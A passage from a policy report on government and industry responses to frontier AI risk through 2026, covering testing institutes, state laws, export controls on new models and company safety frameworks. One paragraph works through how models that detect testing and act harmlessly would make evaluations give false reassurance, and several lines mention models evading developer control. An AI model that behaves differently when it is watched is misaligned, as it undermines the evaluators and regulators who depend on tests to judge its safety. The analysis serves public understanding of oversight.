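The White House was also taking a larger part in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that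 the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. A center that the president listens to may do more good than one whose reports nobody reads, but outsiders can't check for political interference if the reports are secret.

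In November, New York State opened a research center at Binghamton University to test frontier systems independently, without waiting for the federal government to act (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). The center may make up for some of the missing publications, but it will be harder for it to replace a federal tester on questions such as biological weapons, where the best tests depend on secrets that a state university doesn't have.

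### Who gets to test first?

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

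The administration also had a practical reason, repeated in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that's very good at finding software flaws will find them in government networks too, and a few weeks' head start would give officials time to fix the worst ones.

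Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and said it was working with the American government to widen access. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had been tightening its control of new models for some time, and by July it was deciding which companies could use the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

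On October 11, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Until then, the better-funded British institute had to wait for the American one. If a company had released a model as soon as the American review ended, the British institute would have had no time to test it beforehand. Britain had no legal way to object. Its access depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as the request showed, of their government.

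### The other institutes and their network

Several other governments set up similar bodies in 2024.

| Body | Started | Where it sits | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A government technology agency | None |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | The federal industry department | None |
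| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | A government-funded research institute | None |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | The European Commission | Can demand information and test models |

The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces a law. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models who don't comply with that law.

Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have run joint tests, partly to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members also work in pairs, and in 2026 the British institute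 deepened its partnership with a new Australian one and issued a joint statement with Germany.

The number of governments that set up AI safety institutes matters for the argument about sleepwalking. Officials in Tokyo and Singapore heard from fewer AI risk advocates than those in London did. But most of these governments had just seen Britain and the United States go first, so their choices are closer to one decision that spread than to half a dozen independent ones.

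### Small budgets next to very large companies

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that to $161 million. If spread over three years, the new money would raise the institute's annual budget by about two-thirds.

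Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, forecast in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centers, computers and other capital goods. At the lower figure, it would spend the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget about every four hours and the American center's every half hour. According to the same Treasury announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits to use their models, more than the government's new money for the AI Security Institute.

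These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, since much of Alphabet's spending serves search and cloud customers, and testing a product costs far less than making it. But an organization that tests AI has to compete with the companies for staff and pay for a lot of computing to push a model to its limits. Both costs rise with the industry's spending, and $10 million a year would hire few of these people.

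### A gain in state capacity, and what testing can't do

Before 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a frontier model was dangerous had to ask the company that made it, but a British minister can now ask a government body with more than 100 technical staff. That body has outlasted two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Sunak with creating "a global asset," according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

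The institute's directors had just sent Burnham a letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it. Pessimists say societies lack this kind of channel. Burnham had another one too, since he said people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed.

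David Krueger, an AI researcher and former Cambridge professor, is much less impressed. He helped set up the British institute for six months and left in early 2024. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* recounts that he has since suggested many of the methods are inadequate, calling them "silly" and "BS." Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He wants enforceable international limits on what AI systems can do, and suggests that the surest way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

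There is a good argument for his criticism. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the tests catch 14 of them. The other 6 pass along with the 80 harmless models, so a model that passes has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 percent. Now suppose that most of the dangerous models can detect when they're being tested and act harmlessly, so the tests catch only 2. A model that passes then has an 18 percent chance of being dangerous, so passing provides almost no reassurance. Some models' written reasoning already includes statements that they seem to be in a test.

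The directors concede part of this in their letter, writing that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Krueger would probably ask why a government that believes this is still testing models instead of stopping them. But the kind of treaty he wants would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and the institutes are among the few places that train them.

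The tests also do little for people outside government. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticized safety claims for still relying entirely on tests run by the companies or by vendors the companies had picked. That leaves out the British institute's tests, but American customers and journalists can no longer get a second opinion from their own government.

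### Five tests of an adequate response

Britain does best at paying attention. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and made human control of AI the core of his plans for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The American government is half-alert at best, because it pays attention mostly to hacking and to staying ahead of other countries.

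The British institute also has real expertise. Its American counterpart did good work in 2024 and 2025, and may still be doing it in private. But it has lost two directors in a year, so it will struggle to keep its best people.

Neither institute has binding power. The American testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, and so is the safety pact that Trump proposed in September, when he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing." Burnham wants independent experts to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies, where some evaluators already work by invitation. For now he is offering developers the institute's help, and the institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The United States has shown that a government can control access to models. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest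 models to any foreign national. But the White House holds that power, not the people who test the models.

The institutes began quickly by the standards of government. Britain had one less than eight months after the release of GPT-4, and by June 2024 the institute was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But in the 15 months between GPT-4's release and June 2024, METR's time horizon would have grown about 12-fold if it doubled every 131 days. The directors' warning that AI could outrun oversight "on the current course" suggests they don't think the rest of the response is keeping up.

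The institutes' priorities are hardest to judge. The British institute studies loss of control as well as misuse, and it funds alignment research, which Bensinger would care about most. Its alignment fund started with £15 million, about as much as Alphabet planned to spend every hour in 2026. The American center's published work leaned toward security and foreign competitors, and nobody outside the government can now see what it works on.

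## What have lawmakers and regulators done since 2023?

The AI safety institutes can't compel a company to do anything, so that power has to come from lawmakers and regulators. By December 2026, the European Union and a few American states had passed laws that bind frontier developers, but the US Congress had not. The Trump administration had more say over the release of new American models than any of those lawmakers, because it had found a way to apply export controls to the models.

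| Place | What binds frontier developers | Who has to comply | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Mainly developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
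| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | Export controls, case by case | Whichever developer the Commerce Department names | Penalties under export law |
| Britain | No law specific to frontier models | – | – |
| China | Security reviews, registration, labels on AI content | Companies offering AI services to the Chinese public | Depends on the law broken |

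The European, Californian and New York laws all classify a model by the number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it. A company with 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in about two weeks and 10^26 in about 145 days. The measure is convenient because a company can calculate it before the model is finished. But Anderljung and Korinek (2024) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that computing power is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and that those capabilities are only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

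### The American states

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. A violation that led to deaths or serious damage could have brought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

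Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He thought it was too broad and didn't properly reflect risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology trade group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that, partly because of this controversy, state lawmakers began to focus less on making developers liable for harm and more on making them publish their safety plans.

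Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employee whistleblowers. An incident counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The New Republic notes that the risks the law covers include a model evading its developer's control.

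The main weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes its own framework, so a company can comply by promising very little. The maximum fine is also only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. But a company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it, so journalists and rivals can criticize it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects its choices to matter well beyond the state.

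Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that greatly weakened New York's RAISE Act before she signed it in December 2025. The legislature's version allowed fines of $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The changes cut the fines by at least 90 percent and removed the ban. New York's law will still be stricter than California's in one way, because developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

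Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three state laws could become a national standard in practice, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

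### Biden's order and the fight over state laws

The federal government began with voluntary safety commitments, which seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. That October, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. The order was binding, but it gave officials little power to act on this information. Anderljung and Korinek warned that if Commerce Department officials learned a dangerous model was about to be released, they would have no clear way to stop it.

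President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He soon told officials to end Biden's other measures for regulating advanced AI (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

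Later proposals would have limited state AI laws less. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three most serious frontier AI bills would have overridden stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

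### Do companies now need permission to release a model?

In practice, leading American developers do this when the model is among the most capable, though no statute requires it. The executive order that started the process expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. It created a secret test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." A participating developer then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier version allowed 90 days. Politico called the change the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

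The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and that companies don't know how to qualify as trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the work. These laboratories already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers.

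On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the detailed testing framework, but it didn't release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests are voluntary and concern hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models it covered.

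By then the administration had already acted against a company that refused a "voluntary" request. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), describes a concern that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

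Two weeks later the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. In its letter, the department noted that the company had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the department lifted the remaining restrictions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

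Without waiting for a letter of its own, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

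This evidence comes from only two companies, but one example may be enough to make others comply. The September request to keep new models from British testers also implied that an American review normally comes first. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still presenting export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

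The power doesn't reach Chinese developers, and it rests on a 2018 export law and a private notice telling one company that it needs a license. Members of Congress called this a "significant new application" of the law in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Export controls are also poorly suited to an AI system that might escape human control. Such a system could be dangerous inside its developer's own computers, and restricting foreigners' access would do little to prevent that if the remaining staff were all American.

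A secret system also gives the president wide discretion. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines the government naming the Republican Party a trusted partner and refusing the Democrats before an election. It has no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But without published criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety decision from a favor. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the June decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own assessment.

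### A safety pact without penalties

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord had no deadlines, but the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

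Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and have hired an external auditor to do the same. By the end of January 2027, it must write standards for its internal controls and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping the agreement. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing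 a deadline.

A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but we still wouldn't know what the auditor will be allowed to see or publish. The companies also agreed to monitor "key areas" that nobody has fully defined yet, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. Still, these companies all saw what happened to Anthropic in June, so they may take a request from this White House more seriously than its legal status suggests.

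### Why Congress stalled

Congress had a good opportunity to act in September 2026, when AI companies were warning about the dangers and asking for rules. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thought it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But paying more attention wouldn't remove most of the obstacles.

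President Trump opposed new restrictions, calling the danger a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), which quotes both men, reported that neither party had united behind a plan.

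Lawmakers proposed plenty of plans. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. Obernolte and Trahan wanted published safety frameworks. All three bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to pass.

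John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working on another bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

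Lawmakers also had little time, as the House was about to leave until early November, and some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until it had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Most of these politicians knew about the warnings, but they disagreed about whom to believe and who should make the rules, and an election was coming.

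In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill, and thought the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation the following month.

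### Three stronger bills

By early December, lawmakers were considering three more ambitious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
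| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can block a model | Order from the regulator | Refusal to approve its release | Order from the commerce secretary |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Binding standards and limits on the pace of development |

FRONTIER revises Obernolte and Trahan's earlier bill. It drops the three-year override of state laws, and Obernolte is not a sponsor. MONITOR would turn the administration's current practice into law, which would at least give the power to approve models a legal basis.

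Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release, so it would cover the period when a misaligned model might first cause trouble. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. That should encourage companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it would be a weaker incentive to prevent disasters too costly for them to pay for.

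SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with how fast AI develops. The regulator could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," or on the inputs to developing a model, such as computing power. It could also require a given level of human oversight. In effect, the regulator could ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

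Such limits would be hard to write. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to check, but companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If a developer's methods became three times as efficient every year, a freeze on its computing power would still allow the equivalent of a threefold increase each year. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem but would need a reliable way to measure them, and METR has found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. American limits also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so they could end a race within the United States but not the one between countries.

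The bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 18-fold over those 18 months. Lawmakers can't simply remove the delay, because a new regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. They could shorten it for the testing rules, or fund the regulator to start hiring before the law takes effect.

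SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Europe, Britain and China

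The European Union's AI Act imposes the most demanding duties in force. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how their models work, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk." The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

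Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. However, developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and education. According to The National Law Review, some of those rules now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others in August 2028, a year later than planned. Pessimists can fairly call this a retreat, but the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so it changes little for someone mainly worried about losing control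 of a frontier model.

Britain has an expert institute but no law of this kind. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it hasn't yet done so. General laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, apply to AI companies but don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

China regulated AI chatbots earlier than most countries. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These binding rules mostly serve the government's concern with what people read and say. They don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to the public in China, and official guidance that discusses loss of control is voluntary.

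The Chinese rules are useful evidence of how governments respond without prompting from the AI risk community, because few people would credit that community with them. The Chinese government acted quickly and with real authority when AI threatened something it already cared about. That is encouraging about how fast governments can act, but much less encouraging about whether they would choose the right target unprompted.

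### Using laws that already exist

Regulators can sometimes act under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company advertised safeguards that it didn't use, the FTC could treat this as deception without deciding how dangerous the model was.

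The FTC's powers work slowly, though. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek a fine if the company breaks it.

State attorneys general have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. These cases could make companies more careful about what they release and claim. But they concern harms to individual users, and a company could win or settle all of them without learning how to control a more capable model.

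In early 2024, Anderljung and Korinek looked for existing powers that might stop a dangerous model. They cited the FTC's powers, presidential emergency powers and the Energy Department's authority over weapons technology, but thought none of them suited the purpose. Their examples did not include export controls. People who predict a weak response may miss such options because officials often discover what an old law can do only when they urgently need it.

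### Fast orders and slow laws

Lawmakers and regulators are paying much more attention to AI risk than they did in 2023. Members of Congress are now writing rules about AI systems that build other AI systems, although the president and the House speaker were dismissing the danger as recently as September. Expertise is less consistent. The NSA knows a lot about hacking, but California's AI incident reports go to an office better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. SAFE would need government evaluators inside every leading company, but the federal testing center has a budget of $10 million.

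European regulators have binding power over AI companies by law, while in the United States that power depends mostly on the president's discretion. The European rules and US state laws cover loss of control, but the test that matters most for an American release is about hacking, and few measures in force anywhere directly limit how a company may use AI in its own research.

How quickly lawmakers and regulators have acted depends on the kind of measure. The table counts time from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The last row assumes Congress passes SAFE at the start of July 2027 with its delay unchanged.

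| Measure | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| China's rules for public AI services take effect | 5 |
| Biden orders companies to report on large models | 8 |
| Europe's duties on general-purpose models begin | 29 |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | 34 |
| The European Commission can fine developers | 41 |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 46 |
| Most of SAFE takes effect | 70 |

Optimists will point out that regulation has increased. Frontier developers had almost no specific legal duties when GPT-4 came out, and now they have them in some of the world's largest markets. Trump came to office promising to deregulate AI, but his administration ended up approving individual models. Officials also moved fast when they were frightened. The order that took Mythos's successor offline came only about two months after Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do.

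Pessimists will point out that politicians often blocked, weakened or delayed measures before they could do much. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul cut New York's fines, Trump revoked Biden's order and shortened the review in his own order, and Europe postponed its high-risk rules. After Trump revoked Biden's order, American developers had no federal duty to tell anyone about a dangerous model, and 17 months passed before the government first used export controls on one.

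Both readings fit the evidence, but they describe different kinds of response. A single official could impose the fast measures in an afternoon and lift them within weeks, while the measures that will outlast a president took about two and a half years or more. An emergency order can allow time for slower work on standards and testing, but in the United States most of that work still depends on bills that Congress hasn't passed.

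## What safety work have AI companies done of their own accord?

Because the strongest bills are still waiting in Congress, American AI companies decide much of their safety work for themselves. Since 2023, the leading companies have tested models for dangerous abilities, published safety policies, withheld a powerful model from the public and let outside researchers into their offices, mostly before any law required it. They have also weakened or broken promises that became inconvenient. By autumn 2026, some of their leaders were asking the government to slow the whole industry down.

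### Why a company would bother

Much safety work makes a product better. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files, so a developer has to make its models reasonably obedient before it can sell them. Lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies a reason to work on safety, but they do little about flaws that nobody notices or disasters too large for the company to pay for.

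Companies also compete for staff, and many AI researchers care about safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says that once a few recruits had named a practice, the other companies almost always became much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top."

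This is one executive's account of his own strategy, and recruits can reward only the practices they know about. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, but speeds the field up by staying ahead. Executives who fear for their own lives have another reason for caution, but a company that holds back alone may only fall behind its rivals.

### Promises in writing

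A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components in September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published the first such policy. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If a model reaches that threshold, the company has to add safeguards before release, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft. In the strictest versions, a company that can't make a model safe enough has to stop.

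OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR's list that February included policies from eight companies, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. By the end of the year, twelve companies had published a policy. ARC Evals came out of the AI risk community, so the frameworks are poor evidence of what companies would have done unprompted.

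Later versions were less binding on the companies. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that firm promise in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Instead, Anthropic began to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. By the second report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), the company had already changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

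| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never got its share |
| Anthropic, 2023: add stronger protections once a model might help make biological weapons | Anthropic added them in May 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2023: stop training if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped the firm promise in February 2026 |
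| xAI, February 2025: finish its framework within three months | xAI took about six months |
| OpenAI, September 2026: give outside evaluators "employee-like access" | OpenAI's first agreements allow much less |

A company can formally keep a safety commitment and still fail to carry it out. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic then revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure also counts in the company's favor, since outsiders could hardly have found the gap themselves.

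### Low grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade the leading companies for its AI Safety Index. The scores use a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
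| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

No company got higher than a D in either round for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute wants companies to do far more, so its experts may grade strictly, but strict grading wouldn't explain the large differences between companies.

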